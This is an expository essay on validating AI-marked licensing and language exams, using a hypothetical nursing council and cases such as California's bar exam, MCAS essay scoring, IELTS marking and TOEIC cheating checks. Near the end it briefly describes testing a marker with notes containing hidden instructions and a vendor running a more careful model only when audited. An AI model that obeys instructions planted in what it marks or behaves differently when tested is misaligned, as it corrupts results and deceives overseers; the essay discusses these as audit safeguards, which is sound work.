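The council can use a study of the job to choose which tasks to set, but the study does not show whether the marks for those tasks reflect the skill. In a traditional licensing exam, members of the profession usually wrote the questions and marked the open answers, so people who knew the work turned the list of critical skills into a score. An AI marker may instead have learned to reward phrasing that tended to appear in good notes in the past, so a certificate could be wrong even if the tasks were well chosen. A study of the job also cannot detect covert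 help from a chatbot.

The exception therefore still covers the choice of content, but not how a machine arrives at a mark. A certifier that has a machine write and mark its test should add some follow-up. Kane's objections apply mainly to measures of overall performance, so they leave room for a modest kind. The nursing council needs to know only about nurses' English, so it could ask wards to count how often colleagues misread a nurse's note or had to ring back because a handover was unclear. Some of those mistakes will be the reader's fault, but that should even out over several months and several readers.

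### What follow-up can settle, and how a model outruns it

An agreement study can't show who is right when the AI and the examiners disagree. If the council kept both sets of marks, it could later see which better predicted misunderstandings on the ward. If the two sets correlate at 0.85 with each other, and at 0.25 and 0.20 with the outcome, the council would need almost 900 nurses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to allow for selection, because admitting nurses on the AI's marks restricts the range of those marks more than the range of the examiners' marks.

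Follow-up can also detect a fault that the AI and the examiners share, and it can test the pass mark. If nurses who scored 60 to 62 cause no more misunderstandings than those who scored 75, the pass mark may be higher than necessary. To study nurses below the pass mark, the council could follow the Hawaiian arrangement and let those who scored 56 to 59 work under close supervision while they take English classes.

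An exam may change before the results of a follow-up study arrive. The London students never saw Duolingo's interactive reading task or its simulated conversation. Isaacs and colleagues also suspected that few of their students had drilled for the test because it was still little known, but thousands of universities now accept it. Barkaoui's students entered between 2016 and 2019, so his TOEFL findings concern a version that ETS has since replaced. If the council's vendor changed the marker every four months, the results of a two-year follow-up would apply to a version six releases old.

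Stored answers solve part of this problem. Once the council knows how 500 nurses did on the wards, it can have each new marker re-mark their old handover notes and check whether the new marks predict the same outcomes as well as the old ones did. This takes a day instead of two years. The council can check the rest of the exam faster by having working nurses sit the current version and comparing their scores with this year's ward records. However, these nurses have little reason to try hard and may have learned much of their English on the job.

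Re-marking doesn't work for the simulated patient, because an old transcript contains answers to the old model's questions, and a new model might have asked about something else. The council should therefore change the model that talks to nurses much less often than the one that marks their notes, and start a new follow-up whenever it changes the model that talks to nurses.

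## Failures, surveys and the place of consequences in validity

A follow-up study covers the nurses who passed and went to work. The exam also affects others, such as candidates the council wrongly refused, hospitals that can't fill their shifts, and colleges that rearrange their courses around the marking criteria. Since the 1990s, theorists have argued over whether such effects are part of validity.

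### The dispute over consequences

Messick included the effects of using a test in his single judgement of validity, but a bad effect counted against the meaning of the scores only if it came from a fault in the test, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a region's low pass rate would count if the speech recogniser wrongly transcribed what its nurses said, but not if their colleges taught no English.

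Shepard went further in *The Centrality of Test Use and Consequences for Test Validity* (1997). She argued that people use a test to bring something about, so every use rests on a claim about effects. Some American schools used readiness tests to hold young children back for a year. Even if such a test could identify the least prepared children perfectly, the policy would fail if the extra year did not help them. Kane agrees that effects matter, but treats them as part of the argument for using the scores, not the argument for interpreting them. A critic can therefore accept that a nurse's score of 58 is accurate and still reject the rule that bars her from the register.

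James Popham argued in *Consequential Validity* (1997) that validity is the accuracy of the conclusions people draw from scores. Misusing a score does not make those conclusions less accurate, so in his view it does not make the score invalid. He also feared that including consequences in validity would confuse the teachers and officials who use the term. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden took a still narrower view in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They held that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. By their definition, a thermometer is valid even in a hospital with a bad policy for treating fevers.

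Cizek's best argument is that evidence about what a score means and evidence about how it is used can't make up for each other. Even if using a typing test made wards safer, the test would not measure English. Nor would an accurate English test excuse a harmful rule based on its scores. Combining both kinds of evidence into a single verdict may tempt people to let one offset the other.

These critics all think effects matter, but they disagree with the other side over who must collect the evidence and what that evidence can change. Suppose the nurses' exam measures English accurately, but after two years rural hospitals can't fill their night shifts because too few local nurses pass. On Kane's account, the council has to investigate this itself, because its case for the exam includes the claim that patients will be better off, and the findings could oblige it to change the pass mark or give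 up the exam. Borsboom and colleagues would consider the exam as valid as before and leave the health ministry to decide what to do. Cizek would ask for judgements of both validity and use but keep them separate, with evidence on use coming partly from policymakers.

Critics of treating consequences as part of validity have the stronger argument about the word, since "accurate but harmful" describes the problem more clearly than "invalid" does. The wider view has the stronger argument about certifiers' duties, because certifiers expect to publish evidence of validity but few expect to publish evidence of effects. Leaving the effects to another party works only if that party has both the data and the power to halt the exam.

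### California's bar exam

The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, wanted to save money by letting people take its exam at home. Its usual supplier of multiple-choice questions doesn't allow that, so in August 2024 the State Bar signed a contract with Kaplan, a test-preparation company, for new questions. That left six months for work that may take the usual supplier three years, according to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026).

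In October, State Bar staff noticed that the new questions didn't cover some required topics. They asked ACS Ventures, the State Bar's adviser on psychometrics, to fill the gap, and it drafted questions with generative AI. Nobody now at the State Bar can say who made that decision. Staff didn't tell the executive director or the governing board. The state's Supreme Court, which has the final say on admitting lawyers, found out after the exam from a remark near the end of a press release (At the Lectern, *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court*, 2025).

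About 4,200 people took the exam in February 2025. ACS Ventures analysed their answers and flagged 40 of the 200 questions. Some were too easy or too hard, some had wrong options that hardly anyone chose, and on others the strong candidates did no better than the weak ones.

| Source of questions | Number | Flagged for statistical faults | Left out of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Ventures, using AI | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
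| Kaplan | 117 | 19 (16%) | 17 (15%) |
| The State Bar's exam for first-year law students | 54 | 8 (15%) | 6 (11%) |

The auditor treats both of the last two columns as evidence against the AI questions, but only the second-to-last is convincing. A gap as large as 45% against 16% would arise by chance far less than one time in a hundred. The gap in the last column, 21% against 13% for all the other questions, could easily be due to chance.

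Even the first gap doesn't isolate the effect of AI. ACS Ventures, which specializes in statistics, wrote its questions in a hurry and on topics that the other sources had missed. On the other hand, 11 of its questions had already done well in a trial exam in November 2024. Most of the others lacked that advantage, because the State Bar had tried out only 35 of the 200 questions in advance.

Expert review missed many of the faults. A panel of law teachers and recently qualified lawyers read the questions without knowing who had written them. The panel found problems in only 17 of the 29 questions that the State Bar later left out of the scores. One expert then covered all seven subjects, while the usual supplier has two experts for each. Twelve days before the exam he reported possible legal errors in six questions, but the State Bar had already printed the papers. ACS Ventures wrote some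 of the questions, ran the review panels and analysed the results, so it was partly checking its own work.

The software that delivered the exam hurt candidates much more than the questions did. Screens froze, the program crashed, and many people could not paste their notes into their answers. After the November trial, the State Bar had already received about 200 emails and a letter from 11 law school deans describing similar problems. The vendor blamed candidates' computers. The State Bar raised its hardware requirements but did not test the vendor's servers.

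The trial, held on 8 and 9 November, also came too late to change the plan, because the State Bar could go back to its old questions and an in-person exam only until 1 November. On Kane's view, the complaints were evidence that could have stopped the exam, but the State Bar's schedule left no chance to act on them.

The Supreme Court lowered the raw score needed to pass and ordered a return to the old questions for July, as Horvitz & Levy (2025) reported. The State Bar refunded some fees and waived others. Together, the scoring adjustments raised the pass rate from about 36% to 65%, so roughly 1,200 more people passed. The rate was 33.9% a year earlier and 30.8% in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Nears Its Next Exam Decision* (2026).

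Some of those 1,200 would surely have passed a working exam and others would not, and nobody can tell which from answers typed between crashes. The remedy therefore moved part of the risk from the candidates to their future clients. Cizek's separation lets us say that the adjustment may have been fair to people who had sat through a broken exam, even though it made a pass weaker evidence of competence.

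The State Bar now plans to use three experts for each subject, and its governing board must approve any use of AI to draft questions. The State Bar of California (2026) accepted the auditor's recommendations but disagreed with some of the findings, which it did not discuss because it is in litigation with the vendor.

### Essay marking in Massachusetts

Massachusetts scores its state school tests, known as MCAS, with software trained on essays marked by people. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (*Boston.com*, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell found that some pupils' scores didn't match their essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who re-marked it gave it 6.

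The testing contractor investigated and found that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had wrong scores. The errors affected 145 school districts. The contractor had the essays marked again, and the state considered the matter closed by early August, before families normally receive their reports. The state education department attributed the errors to a temporary technical problem.

People also mark 10% of the essays to check the software. If the errors were spread evenly, that sample contained about 140 of them, so the check had plenty of chances to catch the fault. But 140 bad scores among 75,000 are easy to miss amid ordinary disagreement between markers. If the errors averaged three points, as Lowell's did, they shifted the average score by less than 0.006 points. A certifier that monitored only averages or kappa would have missed the fault, but one that reviewed every essay where the human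 and software scores differed by five points or more would probably have found it in a day.

Seeing the essay and the score side by side, and knowing the pupil, gave the teacher an advantage over the official check. The state also gives districts a set period to report discrepancies before results become final, so the complaint arrived while the score was still easy to correct.

### Two years of wrong IELTS results

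Between August 2023 and September 2025, computers gave wrong marks in 93,865 of about 7.7 million on-screen IELTS reading and listening tests. Candidates don't get to see their marked answers. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, announced in June 2026 that 62,794 people had received wrong results, and fined the awarding body, Cambridge English, £875,000.

The marker compared typed words with a list of correct answers written by people, and used no machine learning. *Cambridge fined £875k for automated test blunder* (Camden, 2026) describes two faults. Answer keys got into the wrong order when they were transferred between two computer systems, and the marker sometimes gave no credit for a correct word typed with an accent or umlaut, although IELTS policy is to ignore such marks. The second fault probably most affected people who type these marks by habit because their first language uses them,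 so a DIF analysis by first language might have exposed it.

Cambridge English discovered the errors only when it updated its error-monitoring system, and it then corrected every affected result. Overall scores rose for 20,602 people and fell for 1,115, nearly always by half a point on the nine-point scale. Cambridge English spent more than £6 million on refunds, compensation and other remedies. It identified four people whose wrong results had affected a visa decision, all of whom later retook the test and met the standard. Ofqual found no evidence of wider serious harm but acknowledged gaps in the data, and universities have no reason to keep track of applicants they rejected over half a point.

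All the theorists would call this a fault of measurement, because it fails even the narrowest definition of validity. The case is a useful check on the others because it shows that an automated exam can fail without AI. A simple program that made no judgements went wrong for two years at one of the most experienced test makers in the world.

### Voice recognition and the TOEIC certificates

In 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* filmed organised cheating at two British centres that ran TOEIC, an English test from ETS. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, accepted the test for visas. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to multiple-choice questions.

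ETS responded by running voice recognition software on recordings from about 66,000 tests to find voices that appeared under more than one name. It was checking an assumption in the scoring link, that the English on the recording is the candidate's own, rather than marking anyone's English.

The software flagged 88% of the tests. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged test, and ETS rejected 42% of the matches because there was some doubt. ETS declared 33,663 of the 58,458 British tests invalid and 22,476 questionable, and cleared 2,222. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

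The Home Office told people with invalid results that their visas had ended and that they must leave at once. Five officials had visited ETS to see the method, but none was an expert in it, and the Home Office did not ask for an expert opinion for two years.

Its expert then started from a 2% error rate in an earlier TOEFL trial and reasoned that the listeners, because they had rejected so many matches, would have brought the rate well below 1%. An expert for the National Union of Students had earlier estimated an error rate of 1% to 20% for the software and up to 30% for the listeners. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well its listeners performed. The error rates matter because of the number of people involved.

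| Share of invalid results that were wrong | Where the rate comes from | Wrongful accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ceiling set by the Home Office's expert | About 340 |
| 2% | Trial of voice recognition on TOEFL, before any check by listeners | About 670 |
| 6% | The students' expert's two highest rates multiplied together (20% × 30%) | About 2,000 |

The multiplication in the last row assumes that listeners and the software make mistakes independently. If both struggle with the same poor recordings, the true worst case is higher. The students' expert heard only a few recordings, but half of those fell below the minimum standard for voice analysis.

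The table also obscures the difference between two error rates. A trial measures how often the software wrongly matches an honest person, but the accused need to know how many of the people it matched were honest, which depends on how common cheating was. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches 1% of honest candidates and correctly matches 95% of cheats. At a centre where 900 of 1,000 candidates cheated, it would match 855 cheats and 1 honest person, so almost every match would be correct. At a centre where 10 of 1,000 cheated, it would match about 10 cheats and 10 honest people, so only about half the matches would be correct.

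ETS considered each centre's overall record and reclassified some results to fit the local pattern. This makes statistical sense, but an honest candidate at a corrupt centre could lose a visa because of what others had done there.

The National Audit Office concluded that there had been cheating on a large scale. The marks were implausibly high, and the courts had convicted 25 people for organising the fraud. It also found signs of mistakes that the Home Office had not investigated. A hundred of the supposed stand-ins had scored below the level needed to study in Britain, which is unexpected if they were hired for their English. Only 93 of the people whom ETS cleared had the highest level of fluency, although similar tests have many such candidates. Honest candidates with excellent English may therefore have been especially likely to be suspected.

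By March 2019 Britain had forcibly removed about 2,500 people with TOEIC results on file, and some 7,200 had left voluntarily, though not all of them because of the test. The tribunals had heard around 12,500 appeals, and individuals won about 40% of those decided at the first level. That figure is not an error rate, because people won for many reasons, including family ties. The Home Office analysed only the first 385 appeals it lost. The person proved their innocence in 17% of these, and the tribunal found cheating unproven in 57%.

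Students found it hard to clear their names. Some who obtained their recordings heard a stranger's voice, which could mean either a stand-in or a mislabelled file. The files lacked their original time and place stamps, so nobody could check which. One student had bank records showing that he was in London on the day the Home Office said he took the test in Leicester, but officials told him he could still have used a stand-in. For some years, many people could appeal only after leaving the country, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that this did not protect their rights.

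Remedies came slowly and case by case. Garden Court Chambers' *Successful TOEIC appellants to be granted 2.5 years Leave to Remain* describes a client, MM, whose university expelled him in 2014. A tribunal found the accusation baseless in 2019, and he received permission to stay for two and a half years. In 2026, three people were still seeking damages in the High Court. In *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office*, the judge, Heather Williams (2026), ruled that the government could not repeat its fraud accusations against the two who had already won their appeals, as Blackstone Chambers explains. The Home Office has settled a few claims, but Eastern Eye's *English test scandal students launch legal action against Home Office* reports that it has no general compensation scheme.

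The Home Office could cancel visas but lacked the access to check ETS's classifications, while ETS had the recordings but did not decide who would have to leave. Borsboom and colleagues would ask only whether a match reliably indicates the same speaker, and would leave the rest to lawmakers. On Kane's approach, the case for acting on the matches would have depended partly on a working appeal from the start, because the checks were certain to accuse some innocent people. The lack of an appeal would then have been a reason not to act on the matches.

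The officials also conflated whether someone cheated in 2012, which a recording may or may not settle, with whether that person has the English to study, which a supervised test can settle in an afternoon. People with questionable results could take another test, while those with invalid ones could not. Retesting everyone would not have caught every cheat, but it would have kept honest students in their courses during the fraud investigation.

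### What candidates think of automated marking

Candidates' opinions are another kind of evidence about effects. Software does all the marking for PTE Academic, an English test from Pearson. According to a research review by Karjus and colleagues, Sandra Leaton Gray and Popov (2025) found that its candidates value the consistency of the marking but question whether a machine can register subtler aspects of a performance. The review also links students' willingness to trust AI marks to how consistent and open the system is.

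Trust of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy, because a marker can be consistently too severe and no candidate could tell from their own result. Candidates may also distrust a marker that marks them fairly. The nursing council should still care about their opinions, because good nurses who distrust the exam may look for work in another country, and the exam will have no scores for those who never sit it.

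Surveys are much better evidence of what candidates experienced. After the California exam, 53% of about 2,680 people who answered a question on technical problems reported a crash. People with complaints are more likely to reply, so the true share was probably lower. But even if nobody else had a crash, about a third of the 4,200 candidates did. About 400 people also reported being unable to open the documents for one of the tasks. Judged by their scores alone, these people would have looked like weak lawyers.

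### Effects on teaching

Language testers call the effect of an exam on lessons *washback*. Dianne Wall and Charles Alderson found in *Examining Washback* (1993) that after Sri Lanka introduced a new English exam, teachers changed what they taught to match it but hardly changed how they taught. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues, including Shepard, found that pupils in an American school district did well on the test their teachers had prepared them for and noticeably worse on another test of the same subject.

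The American result is a problem for anyone who wants to keep social effects out of validity. The pressure to raise scores was a social effect, and because of it a high mark was no longer good evidence of skill in mathematics. Popham could correctly answer that this makes the scores less accurate in his own sense, but a certifier would find that out only by studying what happened in classrooms.

Both studies predate modern AI marking, and there is little direct evidence on whether AI markers change lessons, but there is strong reason to expect that they do. A college that discovers what raises marks can teach it to every student, and can use a chatbot to try out hundreds of variations. If the council's marker rewarded stock phrases, colleges would drill them, and nurses would carry the habit into real handover notes. The exam would then leave patients worse off, even though the marker scored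 each nurse exactly as its designers intended.

The council could find out by collecting lesson plans and homework from 20 colleges, along with real notes written on the wards, a year before it brings in the AI marker and again a year after. For comparison, it would need some colleges whose students sit a different exam, since teaching also changes for other reasons.

The State Bar of California must give two years' notice before any change that would require candidates to prepare in a substantially different way. But a vendor can change the model behind an AI marker overnight, and if the new model marks answers by different criteria, candidates will have prepared for criteria that no longer apply.

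### How often exams fail, and whether people do better

We cannot calculate a failure rate from these cases, because each came to light through luck or persistence, such as a teacher rereading an essay or a company improving its monitoring. The errors that nobody noticed are likely to be small and steady. For example, a marker that took 2 points off every nurse from one region would not produce an absurd zero that a teacher might notice.

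A random check would let the council estimate its error rate. Suppose it issues 20,000 results a year and complaints reveal 40 wrong ones. Experts then re-mark 1,000 of the results, chosen at random, and find 10 wrong. This implies about 200 wrong results that year, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 370, so complaints would have revealed about a fifth of them.

The cases also lack a comparison with people doing the same job. Human marking goes wrong too, as the successful appeals in Estonia showed, but it seldom makes headlines because the errors are scattered. *Regulatory actions against AQA* records that Ofqual gave AQA, an English exam board, notice of a fine over its reviews of marking in 2016 and 2017. Neither example shows whether the AI marker in Massachusetts made more or fewer mistakes than teachers would have made on the same 750,000 essays.

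California comes closest to a fair comparison, since the same candidates answered human-written and AI-written questions on the same days, and the AI questions performed worse. To separate the effect of using AI from the effect of rushing, the State Bar would have had to give people and AI the same topics, deadline and reviewers. The missing comparison would have been easier to make in the TOEIC case. ETS could have mixed in a few hundred recordings of people whose identities it knew, and counted how often the software and the listeners flagged them as cheating.

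## An audit that would justify high-stakes use

The State Bar of California and the Home Office discovered how weak their evidence was after releasing the results. To find such faults earlier, someone has to test each link of the validity argument before anyone uses an exam to make decisions, and must have the power to stop the exam if a link fails. Existing rules require part of this work.

### Professional standards

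The 2014 *Standards* are the main American reference on testing. They recommend that a test maker that scores complex answers by computer document the basis for its algorithm and how accurate it is. A certifier should choose the content of a licensing exam by its importance to the job, and should not move the pass mark to control how many people pass. Programmes that keep one scale for years should check regularly that it is stable. These rules address most links in the validity argument, but none of the three associations that publish the *Standards* inspects tests, and the *Standards* also warn against being used as a checklist.

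According to the *Testing Standards* page of NCME, one of the three associations, the drafters identified a tension between the use of proprietary algorithms, for example in essay scoring, and test users' need to evaluate them. They left this tension unresolved, and AI has since sharpened it.

A committee named in June 2024 is revising the *Standards*. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that respondents wanted new material on AI, machine learning and automation. In June 2026 the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn, according to NCME's *President's Message* (2026). In October 2026, however, the American Psychological Association's portal, which had hosted the 2023 call for comments, listed no draft, so the 2014 edition remained current. NCME reported in August that it had also set up a task force on responsible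 AI, which plans to write briefs and checklists for practitioners.

The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers wrote the *Guidelines for Technology-Based Assessment*, which cover computer-based tests from design and delivery to scoring, security and fairness. Dozens of invited authors contributed, and the draft was open to public comment until May 2022, according to CREATE Adult Skills. The publishers' association represents companies that sell tests, so the industry helped write its own guidance. Even so, Joanna Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, found that both research and industry guidance treat agreement with human marks as insufficient evidence of validity.

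ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for organisations that certify people. Its 2012 edition requires a certifier to base its scheme on a job analysis, hear appeals, and confirm at planned intervals that each exam is still fair, valid and reliable. Whoever decides to certify a candidate must not have trained or examined that candidate. National accreditation bodies inspect certifiers against the standard, which gives it more force than the *Standards*. But where marking requires professional judgement, it defines an examiner as a competent person, so an accreditor has little in the text for judging an AI marker in that role.

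### Regulators and the law

In England, an organisation that awards qualifications regulated by Ofqual may not use AI as the only marker of a candidate's work. This is partly because Ofqual's rules define an assessor as a person, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. The nurses' exam would break this rule if Ofqual regulated it.

Ofqual (2024) set out its position on AI under five objectives: fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. It updated the paper in July 2026 without changing its approach, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Williamson's working paper is more open to AI marking than the rule. She sees principled arguments for it under the right conditions, and promising uses in checking human markers, but finds no general case for its validity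 in high-stakes qualifications. Each certifier needs evidence for its own candidates, competences and types of question.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses in education covers AI that decides who gets into an institution, evaluates learning outcomes, assesses what level of education a person should receive, or monitors students for forbidden behaviour during tests. An AI marker for a nursing college's final exam is clearly covered. A home English test sold for university admission probably is too, and the software that monitors its candidates may be. The nursing council's exam is less certain, because the council is a licensing body, not a college, but a cautious council would assume it is covered. A model that only drafts questions for people to approve may be exempt, since the Act excludes preparatory work that doesn't materially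 influence a decision.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 for the uses on the list, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the exact date as 2 December. The amendment also gives companies more freedom to process sensitive personal data when they look for bias, which would help a certifier compare ethnic groups.

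From that date, the company behind a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. Under the Act as passed in 2024, companies check most educational systems themselves and repeat the check after a substantial modification. The Act therefore requires a certifier to assemble much of an audit file but not to show it to an independent auditor first.

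EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Where the law allows such decisions on the basis of consent or a contract, a person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, these rules might apply to a test company even when a university makes the final choice.

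### What certifiers publish about themselves

Duolingo published *Responsible AI Standards* for its English test in 2023, under the headings of validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. ETS has a similar document, *Responsible AI for Measurement and Learning* (Johnson, 2025), which draws its principles from those of other bodies, including the OECD, UNESCO and the associations behind the *Standards*. Each organization's own employees wrote its principles.

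Buyers can learn from such documents what a company has promised to examine, and its staff can use them to argue for a delay or an extra study. But the documents rarely specify a result that would oblige the company to stop. A company can keep the promise "We evaluate our marker for fairness" whatever it finds. It would have to act on a bad result if it promised instead, "We withdraw the marker if any language group's marks differ from examiners' marks by more than 0.10 standard deviations."

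Outside reviews exist, but most are connected to an interested party. Cushing wrote for ETS, and Ren and Blackhurst wrote for IELTS, so each report came from a rival of the test it criticised. Duolingo published the 2021 review of its own scoring and supplied unpublished data for the London study of students' grades. These connections don't make the findings wrong. A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but it also chooses which faults to look for and usually sees only public documents.

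The reviews with the best access came from public bodies. The California State Auditor could demand the State Bar's internal records, so it could report which staff had known about the AI questions. Both that audit and the National Audit Office's inquiry into the TOEIC certificates took place after the harm had occurred.

### An audit file for the nurses' exam

The nursing council can turn its four-link argument into a file of claims that an auditor could refute. Before seeing any results, the council writes down the evidence each claim needs and the finding that would make it give up the claim. It also lists the events that would make the evidence out of date. In the last column, "ETS" marks a threshold from the 2012 framework or from ETS's scale for differential item functioning (DIF). The other thresholds are proposals for this invented exam, and another certifier would have to reconsider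 them.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Finding that would refute it | Redo after | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover the English that wards require | A study of wards; a panel with no tie to the vendor sorts 200 questions that candidates received | The fit between marks and ward use is below 90 out of 100, or the exam omits a use that could endanger patients | New question pool; change in ward work | Proposal |
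| The English is the nurse's own | Outsiders whom the council hires to cheat; repeated runs of low-effort strategies on any task with an assistant | The council can't show that cheats get through less than 10% of the time, or that the AI floor is below 0.10 | New assistant; stronger public chatbots | Proposal |
| The AI marks as examiners do | 500 notes from the full range and 140 near the pass mark, which two examiners mark without seeing the AI's marks | Correlation or kappa below 0.70, or more than 0.10 below that of two examiners; average gap above 0.15 standard deviations | New model or prompt | ETS |
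| The AI's severity does not change results at the pass mark | The 140 notes near the pass mark | Average gap above 1 point | New model or prompt | Proposal |
| The AI rewards clear, safe communication | 100 pairs of notes that test padding, hidden instructions and dangerous errors | Padding or hidden instructions raise the average mark, or the dangerous note wins in more than 5% of pairs | New model or prompt | Proposal |
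| The exam treats language groups alike | 200 double-marked notes per group; marks from human and automatic transcripts; DIF analysis | A group's marks differ from the examiners' by more than 0.10 standard deviations, or a question has large DIF that the panel can't justify | New model, question pool or population | ETS |
| Caste and class do not lower a mark | 200 borderline notes, each under two names; volunteers' notes that examiners mark without names | The confidence interval includes a penalty above 1 point | New model, prompt or population | Proposal |
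| Another sitting would give a similar score | 200 nurses take the whole exam twice | Standard error above 3 points | New simulated patient; shorter exam | Proposal |
| Scores keep their meaning after an update | Old and new versions mark the same anchor set, which examiners have also marked | After equating, the versions disagree on more passes and fails than two examiners do | New model or prompt | Proposal |
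| Nurses with higher scores use English better at work | Counts of misunderstandings for at least 190 nurses over a year | No relationship, in a study able to detect a correlation of 0.20 | New simulated patient; new population | Proposal |
| A pass means safe English | Judges set the pass mark; independent examiners retest 185 nurses who passed | The council can't show that at least 90% have adequate English | New pass mark, population or use | Proposal |
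| The council finds its own mistakes | Experts re-mark 1,000 results a year, chosen at random | Complaints reveal fewer than half of the errors that the random check implies | Every year | Proposal |

Four kinds of change require the council to return to the audit. If the model changes, the council must repeat most of the marking checks in the table, which it can do within days on stored notes. If the question pool changes, it must repeat the content review and the DIF analysis. If it begins to admit nurses who trained abroad, it has a new population, and must check the marker on their languages and follow some of them onto the wards. A new use needs its own argument. If hospitals start ranking applicants by score, for example, nothing in the table supports that use, and the council should tell them so.

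Some rows are harder to pass than they look. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of cheats get through, the council must hire 29 people to cheat and catch every one, by the same arithmetic as for the AI floor. Their English must be inadequate, because a fluent actor would pass without cheating.

The rows with many comparisons will produce false alarms. Suppose the marker treats 30 language groups identically, and its differences from the examiners on individual notes have a standard deviation of 6 points. With 200 notes per group, at least one group has about a 43% chance of crossing the limit of 0.10 standard deviations, or 1 point. The auditor can retest any flagged group on 200 new notes and reject the marker only if the group crosses the limit again, which cuts the chance of a false rejection to about 1%. The retest also makes real faults harder to detect. A group that truly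 loses 1.5 points would cross the limit once with probability 0.88 but twice with probability 0.78.

The council should start with the trials of cheating and of misleading notes, because they are cheap and the AI is most likely to fail them. The follow-up on the wards takes two years. Until the results are in, the council could keep a human examiner for one of the conversations. The examiner's scores could also be compared with the AI's.

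### Who gets to look inside

An auditor who has only the company's documents can check almost none of these rows. Companies have real reasons to refuse further access. A leaked question pool is worthless, the model may be a trade secret, candidates gave their recordings only to the company, and the auditor may later work for a competitor.

Giving auditors a copy of the model would help them less than it seems. In Williamson's comparison of marking systems, experts can fully explain marks only from the older engines that combine features people chose. Nobody can fully explain a generative model's marks, and the tools that try to can mislead. An auditor with a copy would still have to learn how the model marks by giving it answers, which the company can allow without handing over the model.

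The auditor needs three things that companies seldom grant: permission to send the marker any number of answers of its choosing, the right to sample the raw records so that the company doesn't choose which sittings to show, and the freedom to publish. Candidates' data can stay on the certifier's computers, and the separate body that holds the caste and language labels can join those labels to the scores and release only group results.

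With this kind of access, the company could still run a more careful model for the auditor than for the candidates. Volkswagen cheated diesel emissions tests similarly, with software that recognised when a car was being tested. The auditor can guard against this by submitting prepared notes in live sittings under invented names and comparing the marks with those from the official audit.

Who pays for an audit matters mainly because the payer may control what gets published. Suppose a marker has a fault that any one study would miss 20% of the time. If the vendor commissions three separate studies and publishes only the most favourable, there is a 49% chance that the published study missed the fault. An auditor who registers the tests in advance and publishes every result removes that advantage, whoever pays. It is still better if the vendor does not choose the auditor. If the council added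 $10 to the fee of each of its 20,000 candidates, it would have $200,000 a year for audits that the vendor neither commissions nor pays for directly.

Few people with the expertise are independent of the industry. Even Isbell, who ran the Hawaiian study with McGehee, has received funding from test makers. A certifier could appoint two specialists with opposing ties, one nominated by the nurses' union or a rival test company, and have them agree on the tests before either sees the data.

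### How much evidence a stake requires

Williamson argues that the evidence required should increase with the stakes and with the AI's influence on the final result, so an AI that is the only marker needs more evidence than an AI that checks human markers. She doesn't specify how much, and neither do the *Standards*. The council can derive amounts from its own judgement of harm. If a wrong pass is L times as bad as a wrong refusal, registering a nurse who passes is the better choice only when the chance that the nurse has adequate English exceeds L/(L + 1).

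To check this, independent examiners would retest a random sample of nurses who had passed. The table assumes that 95% of all who passed have adequate English, and that the council wants an 80% chance of showing, at the 95% confidence level, that the share is above the minimum.

| How much worse a wrong pass is than a wrong refusal | Minimum share with adequate English | Nurses to retest |
|---|---|---|
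| 4 times | 80% | About 30 |
| 9 times | 90% | About 185 |
| 14 times | 93% | About 1,270 |
| 19 times | 95% | No sample is large enough |

The amount of evidence required rises steeply as the minimum approaches what the exam can achieve. If the minimum is higher than that, the council needs a better exam. The retest also has to be very accurate. If the independent examiners wrongly fail 5% of nurses with adequate English and wrongly pass 10% of the others, a group in which 95% have adequate English will appear to have only 91%, and the council could reject a sound exam. To prevent this, the council would have to estimate the examiners' error rates and allow for them.

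The average of 95% also doesn't hold for borderline candidates. A nurse who scores 60 has about an even chance of a true level above 60. With a standard error of 3 points, the council would need a score of about 64 to be 90% sure that an individual nurse is above that level. A council that takes its nine-to-one judgement literally should therefore raise the pass mark and accept that it will turn away more nurses whose English is adequate.

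These demands can shut out small certifiers. One that examines 300 people a year in a rare specialism could never fill the rows for language groups. Williamson expects AI marking to be more viable where a certifier repeats similar tasks with similar candidates, because the evidence is then worth its cost. The e-Assessment Association, which promotes computer-based assessment, responded to Ofqual's July update with *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, which argues that AI's place in exams is settled and the remaining task is to build the evidence and governance for using it at scale. Small certifiers could share that work by pooling anchor sets and commissioning one audit of a marker they all use. Each would still have to check its own tasks and pass mark, and one that can't afford to do so should keep its examiners.

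### Whether a human reviewer repairs a weak link

The most common safeguard is a person who checks the AI's marks. In *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, the English awarding body NCFE makes assessors fully accountable for their marks even when they use AI, and requires them to review its output critically. City & Guilds, another awarding body, warns centres in *Using AI with confidence* that AI could make their marking less accurate. Review gives the candidate someone to appeal to, and a person will notice a full page that received no marks, as the teacher in Lowell did.

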